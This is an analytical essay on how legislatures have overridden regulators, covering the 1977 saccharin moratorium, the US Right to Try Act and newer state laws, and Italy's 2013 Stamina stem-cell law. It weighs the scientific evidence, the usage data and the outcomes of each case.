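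- The government had to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study saccharin, its impurities and its benefits, and also the way the law treated cancer risks in food. The government would pay.

The timetable made little scientific sense. The saccharin study was due within 12 months and the wider study within 15, but a single rat experiment took two to three years. The academy had time to summarize existing research but not to run another experiment like the Canadian one.

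When the moratorium ran out in 1979, the evidence still supported a ban. *Focus on...food safety* (1979) reports that the committee set up under the act proposed a single standard for all food, with low, moderate and high categories of risk, and wanted regulators to consider benefits too. Kennedy expected the idea of considering benefits to be controversial, and noted that existing law still required the FDA to ban saccharin.

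Congress repeatedly extended the moratorium, without rewriting the clause or letting the ban take effect. One extension, *Public Law 99-46* (1985), ran until May 1987, nearly ten years after the original act, and it was not the last. Meanwhile aspartame, a newer sweetener, came onto the market, and the dispute became less urgent. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991.

### How the evidence changed

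Over the next two decades, researchers worked out how saccharin gave rats cancer. *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens* explains the mechanism and gives the federal National Toxicology Program's reasons for removing saccharin from its list of cancer-causing substances.

Saccharin causes bladder tumors in rats by changing their urine. Unlike the many carcinogens that damage DNA directly, it doesn't bind to DNA, and most tests for genetic damage were negative. When sodium saccharin makes up about 3 percent or more of a rat's diet, the rat produces more urine, which is less concentrated overall but contains more sodium. If the urine is also not acidic enough (a pH above 6.5), crystals form in it. The crystals injure the bladder lining, which grows new cells to repair the damage. Over about two years of injury and regrowth, some rats develop tumors.

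This account also explains some of the puzzles of 1977. Male rats normally have a lot of protein in their urine, which may be why they got most of the tumors. The bladder lining grows especially fast around weaning, which may be why experiments that started early in life found the effect most clearly. The estimates of thousands of cases assumed that risk is proportional to dose, even at small doses. But if the tumors depend on crystals that form only at high doses, a can of diet soda a day may carry no risk of this kind.

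Human urine is different enough that the program did not expect the same effect in people. Studies of people were also mostly reassuring. Diabetics, who presumably ate more sweetener than others, had no more bladder cancer than the general population, and case-control studies, which compare patients with similar healthy people, found no overall association.

The program had listed saccharin since 1981 as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans. According to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' *New Scientific Review of Saccharin to Be Discussed* (1997), the government widened its criteria in 1996 to consider how a substance causes cancer, and created a way to petition for a substance's removal from the list. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, then petitioned to remove saccharin. In 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer also judged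 that the way saccharin causes cancer in rats was not relevant to humans. The program removed saccharin from its list in May 2000. Its director, Kenneth Olden, told the Los Angeles Times that the original listing had been "a prudent, protective step" (*Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*).

Congress ended the shop notices in 1996 and repealed the label in December 2000. The sponsor of the repeal named it the SWEETEST Act, and Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin* traces it to that year's health spending bill.

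### The scientists who disagreed

In October 1997 the program's outside scientific advisers voted 4 to 3 against removing saccharin from the list. Their vote was only advisory, and most members of the program's review groups favored removal. One opponent of delisting was Emmanuel Farber, a pathologist who had chaired the National Academy's 1978 panel on saccharin and its impurities.

*Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, gives the objections of Michael Jacobson, who ran the consumer group. He argued that saccharin had caused cancer in several animal organs, not just the bladders of male rats, and that the best human study, by the National Cancer Institute in 1980, had linked sweeteners to bladder cancer. The group also argued that even if the crystal explanation was correct for male rats, saccharin might cause cancer in some other way.

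The animal evidence beyond male rats is weak. Three mouse studies found cancer, but in two the researchers surgically placed pellets of saccharin in the bladder, which is not comparable to eating it. The third found thyroid tumors. Four others found nothing. The human evidence is harder to dismiss. The program accepted that several studies, including the one Jacobson cited, could not rule out a small added risk for some groups, such as heavy users, though the numbers were small. It described any risk to the general population as weak and said it could not be certain there was none.

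Industry started the review and had a financial motive to look for a harmless explanation of the tumors, but that explanation rests on measurements of urine and bladder tissue that anyone can check. The critics had a good case for some doubt about heavy use, but a much weaker one for treating saccharin as a likely danger to ordinary consumers.

### What the case proves

Congress and the experts did not really disagree about the science in 1977, so the episode does not show that Congress knew better. The Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress, agreed with the FDA that saccharin caused cancer in animals and was a potential cause of cancer in people. Congress was suspending the result of its own 1958 statute, which gave the FDA no discretion. In the interlock case, by contrast, NHTSA had chosen the policy.

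The legislators were also lucky. Nobody in 1977 could have known about the crystals, and the best estimates available suggested that saccharin was dangerous. One estimate from the rat data was 600 to 1,200 cancer cases a year, and one from the Canadian study of patients was 1,000 to 2,000, so two separate kinds of evidence roughly agreed. If the lower range had been right, and everyone had drunk a can a day, an 18-month delay would have led to 900 to 1,800 cases. Congress had first accepted the risk for only those 18 months, but its renewals extended the delay to nine and a half years, until May 1987, which would have raised the total to about 5,700 to 11,400 cases.

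Congress reduced the risk of keeping saccharin on the market by leaving the FDA free to respond to new evidence and requiring a label that told consumers about the existing evidence. The label seems to have affected the market. The Independent's *Saccharin taken off list of agents causing cancer* says that it reduced sales and helped rival sweeteners, though aspartame would presumably have taken some of the market anyway. The act is harder to credit with the discovery that cleared saccharin, because the studies it ordered were too short to produce it and scientists could have kept feeding saccharin to rats under a ban. The moratorium mainly kept saccharin on sale in the meantime.

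Congress's moratorium on the ban would have ended by itself if Congress had stopped renewing it. This mattered because a ban under the Delaney clause might have been very hard to undo. Saccharin still causes bladder tumors in male rats, and under the clause, causing cancer in animals is enough to bar an additive. A maker who wanted to bring saccharin back would have had to persuade the FDA that a true finding about rats no longer counted.

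The FDA lost little authority over saccharin and kept its power over every other additive. American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* calls the affair the high point of the regulatory movement of the 1960s and 1970s, and says that sensible regulators have since tried to balance costs and benefits. The Delaney clause still bars the FDA from weighing them for a cancer-causing additive. In January 2025 the agency revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 under a matching clause for colorings because the dye had caused tumors in male rats, though it said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

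## Right-to-try laws and unapproved drugs in the United States

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 let seriously ill patients take certain drugs that the FDA had not approved, without asking the FDA. It was narrower than the saccharin moratorium, which kept a product on sale to everyone. The FDA was already allowing about 99 percent of the requests it received for unapproved drugs, but the act's supporters believed that the agency was keeping dying people from drugs that might save them. Few patients seem to have used the new route.

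### Trial phases and expanded access

A company that wants to sell a new drug normally tests it on people in three phases, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes in *Investigational New Drugs* (2017). In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 80 healthy volunteers to look for side effects and see how the body handles it. Phase 2 tests it on a few dozen to several hundred people who have the disease, and phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand. Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 63 reach phase 2, 19 reach phase 3 and fewer than 10 reach the market. So a drug that has completed phase 1 has had one small safety test and has a roughly 85 percent chance of never winning approval.

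Most patients who get an unapproved drug do so in a clinical trial. Others can't join a trial, because they are too sick, have a second illness or apply after it is full. For them the FDA has expanded access, also called compassionate use, which dates from 1987, according to Crews's *Right to Try*. The doctor must find a company willing to supply the drug and then apply to the FDA. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition and no comparable treatment, and the drug must not be riskier than the disease. The FDA also checks that supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials. An ethics committee (an institutional review board) reviews the treatment plan and the patient's consent.

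The FDA can process expanded access requests quickly. In an emergency, it can agree by phone and take the paperwork later. An FDA official told the Senate in 2016 that the median wait for other requests was four days. According to Healio's *Right to Try fails to show 'edge' vs. Expanded Access pathway* (2021), the agency asks for changes to protect the patient in about 10 percent of cases. It can do so because it has confidential results from the drug's trials and from other patients, which the treating doctor may never have seen.

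### From laetrile to the 2018 act

Legislators first tried to get around the FDA on behalf of dying patients in the 1970s, over laetrile, a substance made from apricot pits and sold as a cancer cure. The FDA kept it off the market because nobody had shown that it worked, but more than twenty states legalized it. The state laws authorized one particular unproven treatment, as laws in Italy and Brazil later did for others, but they could not change federal law, which still barred shipping laetrile between states. Cancer patients sued, and in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979) the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal drug law has no exception for the terminally ill. The National Cancer Institute then sponsored a trial with 178 patients, published in 1982, which found no meaningful benefit and dangerous levels of cyanide in several patients' blood.

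After a young woman with cancer failed to get an experimental drug, her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which argued that dying patients have a fundamental right under the Constitution to take such drugs. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2007, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The campaign that succeeded began in 2014. That March, the case of a seven-year-old boy drew national attention (Bodie 2021, *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, Congressional Research Service). He had cancer and an infection that no approved drug had cured, and his doctors wanted to try an experimental antiviral. The FDA had the power to allow it, but the manufacturer was still testing the drug and refused to supply it. The company's chief executive argued that diverting effort to individual patients could delay approval for hundreds or thousands of others. The company gave the boy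 the drug after the case made the news.

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market research and litigation group, was by then circulating a model right-to-try bill framed around individual freedom. Thirty-three states had passed a version by January 2017. The institute counts 41 by the time of the federal law, and Bodie counts 40. As with laetrile, it was doubtful that a state law could protect a company from the FDA, so supporters also wanted an act of Congress.

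The Senate passed a right-to-try bill by unanimous consent in August 2017. The House passed its own version the following March, 267 to 149, but in May it passed the Senate's bill instead, 250 to 169. President Donald Trump signed it on May 30, 2018. The law is named after four patients with fatal muscle or nerve diseases. But 104 patient advocacy groups, including the lobbying arm of the American Cancer Society, opposed the bill in a letter to House leaders, objecting to its weak protections. Four former FDA commissioners also opposed it.

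### What the act allows

The U.S. Congress's *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) sets conditions for both the patient and the drug. The patient must have a life-threatening disease or condition and consent in writing. A doctor must certify that the patient has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor for this certification.

Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, wanted the law to say "terminal illness", because diabetes and heart disease are also life-threatening but people live with them for decades. Bodie shares the worry that people with manageable illnesses might take extreme risks. The requirement to exhaust approved treatments should rule out most such cases, though this depends on one doctor's honesty.

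To qualify under the federal right-to-try law, a drug must have completed phase 1, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use. It must also be awaiting an approval decision or be in a trial meant to provide the main evidence that it works. The maker must still be developing or producing it. The drug must not be under a clinical hold, an FDA order that stops a trial, usually over safety. Clinical holds therefore leave the FDA one indirect way to block a drug, even though it no longer reviews individual patients' requests under this law.

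| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree, besides doctor and patient | Company, FDA and ethics board | Company |
| Testing required first | Phase 1 may still be under way | Phase 1 complete |
| Rules on informed consent | FDA rules for research on people | Written consent, with no set content |
| Reports of serious, unexpected side effects | Promptly | Once a year |
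| What the company may charge | Direct costs only | Direct costs only |

The act does not require companies to supply drugs. It tries to make them more willing by removing two of their fears, one of which is lawsuits. A company that follows the act is not liable for harm from the drug, and a doctor is liable only for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. Nobody is liable for refusing to provide a drug. The act created no fund to compensate injured patients, unlike the 1986 law that limited lawsuits over childhood vaccines.

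Companies also fear that a very sick patient will do badly on the drug and the FDA will hold it against them. The act forbids the agency to use a patient's outcome to delay or harm the drug's application, unless the company asks the agency to consider it or a senior FDA official explains in writing why the outcome is critical to judging safety.

The Senate also stated in the act's final section that the law "will not, and cannot, create a cure or effective therapy where none exists".

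### How many people have used it

Companies must tell the FDA each year how many patients they have treated under the act, but the act requires the agency to publish only the number of drugs, and it publishes no patient count. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. These are at most 21 different drugs, because a drug supplied in two periods may appear twice. The FDA has not used patient outcomes to judge the safety of any of them, and no company has asked it to consider those outcomes.

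Expanded access is far busier. The table gives the requests for a single patient, from the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, with an earlier average from FDA testimony for comparison:

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015, average per year | 1,196 | 1,185 | 99.1% |
| 2019 | 1,777 | 1,743 | 98.1% |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 9,201 | 99.6% |
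| 2021 | 2,261 | 2,248 | 99.4% |
| 2022 | 2,396 | 2,353 | 98.2% |
| 2023 | 2,288 | 2,261 | 98.8% |

The FDA allowed 17,806 of 17,964 requests for unapproved treatments from 2019 through 2023, or 99.1 percent. Much of the total came from 2020, when doctors made 6,292 emergency requests for biological products, almost certainly for blood plasma from people who had recovered from Covid-19. In the other four years, the agency allowed 98.7 percent of requests, or about 2,200 a year.

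Doctors also report preferring expanded access to right to try. *Expanded Access and Right To Try Requests* (2021), by Marjorie Zettler and colleagues, surveyed 238 community cancer specialists between October 2019 and February 2020. Forty-six percent had tried to get a drug through expanded access and 14 percent through right to try. Of those who tried each route, 89 percent succeeded with expanded access and 73 percent with right to try.

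The survey's right-to-try figures are probably too high. About 33 of the 238 doctors (14 percent) reported seeking access through right to try, and about 24 of those (73 percent) reported success. But only two patients nationwide were known to have used the federal act by June 2019. Some of the doctors had probably used expanded access and called it right to try, since Healio reports that just 27 percent of those surveyed knew the main difference between the two, that right to try bypasses the FDA.

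President Trump has said repeatedly, most recently in April and May 2026, that the act has saved thousands of lives. For its 2026 article *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and the number of patients treated, and got neither. The Goldwater Institute said patient privacy laws prevented it from tracking use. To have saved even 2,000 people, the 21 drugs would have had to save an average of about 95 people each, and most drugs at this stage turn out not to work well enough for approval.

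Because of the same lack of data, nobody outside the FDA and the companies can say whether the act has hurt anyone. The number of people harmed is probably small, since so few drugs are involved. But if a patient has an unexpected reaction, the agency may not hear about it for a year, and by then another patient may have taken the same drug.

### Was the FDA the obstacle?

The 99 percent figure covers only requests that reached the FDA, and a doctor normally files one after a company has agreed to supply the drug. GAO noted in 2017 that little was known about how many requests companies refuse. The figure also excludes patients whose doctors never began the paperwork. Supporters of right to try say the law was meant to help these uncounted patients. The Goldwater Institute argued that compassionate use reached only about 1,000 patients a year while millions had terminal illnesses, according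 to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA struggles to react to ‘right to try’ laws*.

The supporters are right that the 99 percent figure proves less than it seems to, but the act tested their theory. If FDA paperwork had been holding back many companies that were ready to supply drugs, removing it should have led them to do so, yet companies supplied at most 21 drugs under the act in more than six years.

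Companies have reasons besides paperwork to refuse. Early in development, they make only small amounts of a drug and need them for trials. Treating one patient takes staff away from getting the drug approved. Both routes to unapproved drugs limit the price to direct costs, so companies can't profit from providing them. Geiger's *The Montana Experiment* quotes a father who had looked into the federal law for his child and concluded, "It gives a company developing a drug almost no reason to participate."

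Many companies also want the FDA to review each request. In a 2019 GAO survey of 29 manufacturers, 19 said they would consider requests from individual patients, and 13 of those insisted on review by a regulator. Johnson & Johnson's stated reason is that the FDA may know things about a drug's safety that the company and the doctor don't. A company that requires FDA review cannot provide drugs under right-to-try laws.

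Supporters have a better argument about the agency's indirect influence. The FDA decides whether a drug will ever reach the market, so a company may avoid anything that could upset its reviewers, even if they would have allowed it. Manufacturers told GAO they worried that a bad outcome could lead to a clinical hold. That danger seems small. *Expanded Access*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that side effects in expanded access patients had led to only two holds. The FDA says it knows of no case in which such side effects prevented an approval, and it has sometimes used expanded access results to support one. The 2018 act gave companies strong protection against this risk, but they still stayed away. Either this fear was never their main reason, or legal protection could not remove it while they still needed the agency's approval.

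Fernandez Lynch, Salam and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Expanded Access Pathway to Investigational Drugs as an Academic Oncologist*, interviewed 25 cancer specialists at large hospitals in the Northeast. The specialists described expanded access requests as slow, unfunded work. Research money could not pay for the work because expanded access does not count as research, and some hospitals discouraged requests. Most of the specialists still supported the FDA's role and did not consider the agency a barrier. They had staff to help and knew which companies to call, so doctors in small practices may find the process harder.

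Some doctors may also give up because they expect a refusal. In Zettler's survey, only 3 percent of doctors correctly answered that the FDA approves more than 95 percent of expanded access requests, and almost all the others chose a lower figure. The right-to-try campaign had spent years portraying the FDA as the obstacle, which is unlikely to have corrected that impression.

The largest obstacle is therefore getting companies to supply the drugs, and the act did almost nothing about it. The act removed a step at which about one request in a hundred failed. A patient who got a drug through the act would very likely have got it through expanded access too, if the company had been willing to use that route.

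### Did the campaign make expanded access better?

Some critics and supporters agree that publicity about the law helped by teaching patients and doctors that unapproved drugs were available. Alison Bateman-House, a New York University ethicist, told FactCheck.org that the law probably increased awareness, though she considers the claim that it saved thousands of lives a gross misestimate. She added that any patients who benefited were asking for something they could already have had without the law.

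Requests grew from an average of about 1,200 a year in 2010–2015 to about 2,300 in 2023, which fits the awareness theory but doesn't prove it. Doctors interviewed by Fernandez Lynch and colleagues said that how often they discuss expanded access depends on which promising drugs are close to approval, and some mentioned patients reading about drugs on social media. Either the drugs nearing approval or social media could account for much of the rise.

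Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon and senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, also credits the law with forcing the FDA to simplify its application, but the dates only partly support him. The FDA proposed the short form in February 2015 and issued it in June 2016, two years before the federal act. It estimated that the form would take a doctor 45 minutes, compared with eight hours for the old one. In October 2017, also before the act, the FDA let a single ethics board member approve a request, following an instruction in a different law. Project Facilitate, an FDA office that helps cancer doctors with requests, opened in 2019, after the act.

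The state campaign was already well under way when the FDA proposed the short form. By then the boy's case had been in the news, and USA Today had attacked the application process in an August 2014 editorial. The FDA may well have been responding to that pressure, as agencies often do when they expect to be overridden. If so, the threat of a law helped patients more than the law itself did, and Congress did not need to pass one.

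### A supporter's verdict

Singer supported the 2018 Right to Try Act but now calls it a failure. *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (Singer, 2026) begins with RP1, an experimental immunotherapy for advanced melanoma that the FDA declined to approve in April 2026. The agency said the evidence of effectiveness was insufficient and questioned the trial's design, but many oncologists disagreed. Singer writes that the act was supposed to help in such cases, but in practice patients can use it only if others are willing to cooperate. One of the patients the law is named after could not get a drug under it because the companies declined.

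He would take away the FDA's power to block treatment. Independent organizations, public or private, would evaluate drugs and publish competing assessments, and patients and doctors would decide. He doesn't want to force companies to supply drugs, since that would override their freedom for the sake of the patient's.

This would remove companies' reason to fear the FDA, because they would no longer need its approval. It would not make scarce drugs plentiful. It would also remove the main reason companies run large trials, and the certifiers could assess only the evidence that companies chose to produce. Singer accepts that ineffective drugs are a legitimate concern, but replies that the present system also rations treatment by making everyone wait for the regulator's judgment. His point is fair for patients with months to live, but his proposal would apply to all patients.

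Singer's more practical suggestions, published by the Cato Institute in April 2026, would keep expanded access and speed it up. Companies could set up standing plans that any doctor could use without negotiating each case. A short statement from the doctor would replace the application, one ethics board would handle reviews for all hospitals, and the FDA would answer within 24 to 48 hours. Singer would also clarify who is liable and limit reporting to serious, unexpected side effects and basic outcomes. Several of these changes address delays outside the FDA, where most of the problems seem to be.

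### State laws that go further

Some states have since loosened the federal act's conditions. The most common kind of new law covers treatments made for one person, such as a gene therapy designed around a single patient's mutation. The 2018 act can't cover these, because a drug that only one person can use will never go through a phase 1 trial with dozens of volunteers. Deseret News (2026) lists 18 states with laws for individualized treatments, starting with Arizona. Goldwater, which has backed these laws too, testified to the Kentucky Legislature in July 2026 that they keep physician oversight, informed consent and institutional review, which would restore the ethics board that Congress removed in 2018.

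The FDA's review may matter more for individualized treatments than for ordinary drugs. In 2022 and 2023, the agency received 373 non-emergency requests to treat single patients with biological products, which include gene and cell therapies, and did not allow 34 of them to proceed. That is about 9 percent, compared with under 1 percent for other drugs. The figures don't show how many of the 34 were for individualized treatments or why the agency blocked them, but they are the best support in the official data for the idea that the FDA is sometimes the obstacle.

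Montana has gone furthest. In 2023 it removed all its patient eligibility requirements, so healthy people could qualify too. A 2025 law then let licensed centers provide drugs that have completed only phase 1 trials. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, anyone who gives informed consent and can pay may in theory take part, including people who want drugs to slow aging. The law also lets providers profit, which addresses companies' lack of incentive more directly than the federal act did.

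Montana's program opened in July 2026, and the state had approved its first drug by September, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). The article includes a forecast of at least ten applications to the state's review board within a year. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* reports that Niklas Anzinger, a longevity investor who runs a private community in Honduras with a gene therapy clinic, helped write the law. Supporters argue that rich Americans already fly abroad for experimental treatments and might as well spend their money at home, under American doctors.

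Their argument works for people who would have flown to Honduras anyway, but not for those who would never have made that trip although they will drive to a licensed clinic. The usual case for right to try also doesn't apply to healthy customers. A healthy person who takes an experimental drug to live longer risks losing decades of life, and a phase 1 trial is too short and small to reveal harm that takes years to appear.

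New Hampshire passed a similar law in 2025 but limited it to the terminally ill. Other states have passed laws specifically for stem cell treatments. In 2017 Texas allowed experimental ones for people with severe chronic or terminal illnesses, and in 2025 Florida let doctors offer unapproved ones for orthopedic problems, wounds and pain. A stem cell researcher quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce warned in 2017 that companies selling unproven stem cell therapies were among the main supporters of right to try. Those companies may have no plans to seek FDA approval, so they have less to lose by bypassing the agency than developers of promising drugs do.

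A state law does not suspend federal law, as the laetrile patients learned. A company that supplies an unapproved drug in Montana still needs the FDA to allow its trials and eventually approve the drug. Unless the agency promises not to act against participants, cautious companies will probably not take part.

### Federal moves in 2026

In June 2026 Senator Ron Johnson, who had sponsored the 2018 act, and Representatives Diana Harshbarger and Andy Biggs introduced a federal bill for individualized treatments. *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, 2026) says that the bill would cover people with life-threatening or severely debilitating conditions, and that taking part would be voluntary for everyone, so companies could still refuse.

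The FDA had already moved in the same direction in February, when it published draft guidance on approving individualized therapies that have a "plausible mechanism" by which they should work. The Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger argues that the guidance is not enough because it gives patients no enforceable rights and a later administration can change it. That is true, but the 2018 act gave patients no right to a drug either. A statute would mainly give companies and doctors more certainty about what they may do.

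President Trump has also tried to extend the existing act to certain psychedelic drugs. Perrone and Kim (2026), in *Trump signs order to speed review of psychedelics*, report that on April 18 he told his administration to speed up reviews of these drugs, including ibogaine, which some combat veterans have taken up but which carries serious safety risks. The order also directs the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration to open a route to the drugs under the Right to Try Act. According to BioCentury's *Trump’s psychedelic order tests review norms* (2026), the FDA could have done much of what the order contains without instructions, but the right-to-try route is the major exception.

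Psychedelics Today's *Whitehouse Directs FDA, HHS and VA to Expand Psychedelic Research Pathways* points out that an executive order cannot waive the conditions Congress wrote. Ibogaine would still have to complete phase 1 and be in a qualifying trial, and it is unclear whether it meets these conditions. Even if it does, a doctor would need permission to handle it, because federal law puts it in the most restricted class of drugs, and a company would have to agree to supply it.

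## Unproven treatments authorised by law in Italy and Brazil

American right-to-try laws mostly cover drugs that have passed a first safety trial. Lawmakers in Italy in 2013 and in Brazil in 2016 authorised specific treatments that had not passed one. In both countries, patients had already won court orders requiring public institutions to supply the treatment, and the legislature intervened when the medicines agency was losing control of the dispute.

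### Stamina and the hospital in Brescia

Davide Vannoni, a psychologist at the University of Udine, ran the Stamina Foundation, which offered a treatment based on mesenchymal stem cells. These cells come from bone marrow and normally form bone, cartilage and fat. The foundation claimed it could turn them into nerve cells, which doctors would infuse into a patient's blood or spinal fluid. Vannoni told Nature News that each treatment contained five types of cell, one of which would suit whatever disease the patient had (*Stem-cell ruling riles researchers*, 2013). He had published neither his method nor his results.

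*Su origine e sviluppo del cosiddetto caso Stamina* (Cattaneo and D'Ambrosio Lettieri, 2015), the final report of an inquiry by the Italian Senate's health committee, is the fullest history of the affair. Its co-author Elena Cattaneo is a stem cell scientist who had publicly opposed the treatment, so its verdicts are not neutral, but most of its account rests on official records. Vannoni began treating people around Turin in 2007 and later worked in San Marino and Trieste, charging €20,000 to €50,000. He applied for an American patent in 2010, but the patent office rejected the application because it described no method that an expert could reproduce.

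The Stamina Foundation got into a large public hospital, the Spedali Civili in Brescia, through a 2006 ministerial decree that let doctors give unapproved cell therapies to individual patients who were in grave danger and had no effective alternative. The treatment needed supporting scientific data, the patient's consent and the approval of the hospital's ethics committee. In June 2011 the hospital asked the Italian medicines agency, AIFA, whether it could use Stamina's cells. AIFA refused because the foundation did not make them to European manufacturing standards, which guard against contamination. The hospital wrote again in July, and on August 1 AIFA's director replied that he saw no obstacle, although he had not received the documents the hospital mentioned. Treatment began that autumn.

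AIFA inspectors and the health police visited the laboratory in May 2012 and found no detailed protocols and no proper follow-up of patients. The ethics committee had given its approvals on inadequate information. On May 15 a new AIFA director corrected the agency's mistake by banning the hospital from collecting, processing or infusing cells with Stamina.

### The judges who ordered treatment

The hospital and some of the families challenged the ban in the regional administrative court, which refused to suspend it. Families had more success in the labor courts, where they could ask a judge for an urgent order. In August 2012 a judge in Venice allowed a girl with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that kills many affected infants, to continue her infusions. Judges elsewhere soon ordered treatment for people who had never had it.

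*Stem cell therapy*, a review of these cases, found that families won most of them. Judges reasoned that the patients were suffering and had no alternative, that parents had consented and that the prescribing doctor took responsibility. Some added that it was not a court's job to decide whether the method had a scientific basis. In two cases, courts in Rome and Florence considered the evidence, found too little and ruled against the families.

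The argument for treatment is strongest when the choice is between a small chance and none, but there was already some evidence about whether stem cells offered that chance. Doctors in Trieste had given them to five babies with spinal muscular atrophy and reported in 2012 that the disease took its usual course. Vannoni objected that the doctors had not used his exact mixture, but nobody could check this while he kept his method secret.

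Families also had an advantage because they sued the hospital rather than the health minister or AIFA, so the people best able to explain the ban were often not parties to the case. The Senate inquiry recommended requiring patients to sue the minister and the health authority in future.

### From the decree to law 57

In February 2013 a popular television program, *Le Iene*, began weekly reports on sick children whom the authorities were barring from Stamina treatment. The singer Adriano Celentano wrote an open letter in their support. On March 21 the cabinet approved a decree-law, an emergency measure that takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within 60 days. Health minister Renato Balduzzi's decree let public hospitals finish treatments they had already begun, even with cells from laboratories that did not meet European standards. AIFA told *Nature* that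 its ban remained in force.

Thirteen Italian scientists, doctors and legal scholars had already written to Balduzzi to protest. In their letter, which accompanies EuroStemCell's *Scientists raise alarm as Italian Government rules on unproven stem cell therapy*, they accept that people may choose a useless remedy for themselves, but deny that this obliges the government to authorise it or public hospitals to provide it. The distinction matters because Stamina's supporters wanted the national health service to infuse the cells.

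Parliament first made the decree much broader. In April the Senate approved a text, published by the Italian parliament, that opened the treatment to patients with rare diseases for 18 months. Vannoni said the publicity had brought him 9,000 new patients, so the change could have drawn in thousands of people who were waiting. The Senate also removed the treatment from AIFA's control by classing it with transplants. The European Medicines Agency warned that reclassifying cell therapies in this way could expose patients to contaminated or poorly described products.

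In May the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, replaced the 18 months of open access with a clinical trial, according to a research note by the Senato della Repubblica. The deputies set aside up to €1 million for the trial in 2013 and €2 million in 2014. Trial cells had to meet European guidelines, and Stamina's method had to go to AIFA and the national health institute so that others could repeat it. The deputies also confirmed that the cells were a medicine and allowed patients already in treatment to finish. The Senate accepted these changes.

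Law 57 of May 2013 imposed the European guidelines only on the trial. For patients already being treated, it called for cells to be processed in a public hospital's laboratory by "suitable" procedures. This was a weaker quality requirement than some reports suggested. Cossins, in *Italy Orders Trials of Unproven Therapy*, wrote that these patients had to receive cells made to international standards.

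### How many patients?

Sources also disagree about how many people the law covered. Cossins gives 12 and *Nature* gives 32. The official text, in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato del decreto-legge 25 marzo 2013, n. 24* (2013), has no number. It covers anyone whose treatment had begun before the decree, and counts a treatment as begun if the hospital had taken cells for it or a judge had ordered it. The hospital's own figures account for most of the confusion:

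| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 12 | Patients treated in Brescia from October 2011 to April 2012, before AIFA's ban |
| 32 | Patients the press expected the March 2013 decree to cover, probably including those with court orders |
| 36 | All patients treated in Brescia from 2011 to 2013 |
| 149 | People on the hospital's waiting list in early 2014 |
| 503 | Legal actions over the treatment by early 2014 |

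Twelve patients received cells before the ban, and 32 is a better estimate of the number the decree was meant to protect. In all, 36 received cells, so about two-thirds of Stamina's patients in Brescia started treatment after the agency had told the hospital to stop.

### Two panels and one answer

The health ministry appointed a panel of experts to plan the trial. Vannoni missed several deadlines and handed over a method on August 1, 2013. Later that month he said on the radio that it was a simplified version and not the one he used on patients. The panel found that the trial could not go ahead because the documents did not describe the method adequately or define what was in the product, and the donors had not gone through proper screening. The minister announced the decision in October.

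Vannoni appealed, and in December an administrative court in Rome ruled that the panel was not impartial because some members had already spoken against Stamina. The court told the ministry to find independent experts, including foreign ones, or to balance known critics with known supporters.

The court's concern was reasonable, since patients who suspect that a panel has already made up its mind have little reason to accept its answer. But its alternative was poor. Most specialists who had looked at Stamina's claims had rejected them, so equal numbers from each side would have given a fringe view half the seats. The ministry avoided the problem by choosing new people. The seven members of the second panel included scientists working in Paris, Denmark, Colorado and New York. In October 2014 they unanimously reached the same conclusion as the first panel, and the minister called off the trial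 for good, as Grens reported in *Stem Cell Trial Axed—Again*.

Repeating the review took a year, during which a few infusions continued, but it made the verdict much harder to dismiss as the work of Vannoni's enemies.

### Did Parliament's changes limit the harm?

AIFA reviewed the hospital's records for the 36 patients, and its findings are in Camera dei Deputati's *Valutazione aggiornamenti database cartelle cliniche Brescia* (2014). The patients had 12 different diseases and had received a total of 157 infusions by March 2014. AIFA found no improvement that it could objectively attribute to the cells. Some parents had reported better breathing or sleep, or small movements of a limb, but the doctors had not confirmed these with tests. Two adults with fatal diseases had died, and the records did not show whether the infusions had played a part. Patients also had repeated lumbar punctures,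 which can cause headaches, infection and bleeding.

AIFA, Italy's medicines agency, was defending its own ban, and the records were too patchy to prove that the treatment did nothing, because nobody had set up a study. The law could have led to a study only if Stamina had had a method worth testing.

The deputies' changes very probably prevented a great deal of harm. The Senate's version would have let any clinic that met the conditions treat patients with rare diseases for 18 months. A trial would then have had trouble recruiting, because patients could have got the cells without enrolling. Under the final law, dozens of patients received the cells instead of hundreds or thousands.

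*I rischi di una giurisprudenza “compassionevole”* (Paris, 2015), a study of the judges' role, describes the law's influence on new requests as limited. Some courts kept ordering treatment for people the law excluded. The hospital's waiting list helped limit the number of people treated, as did its doctors, nine of whom refused in January 2014 to give any more infusions without a specific court order. That June, a judge in Pesaro appointed Marino Andolina, Stamina's vice president, to carry out an infusion, although prosecutors in Turin were investigating him over the same treatment.

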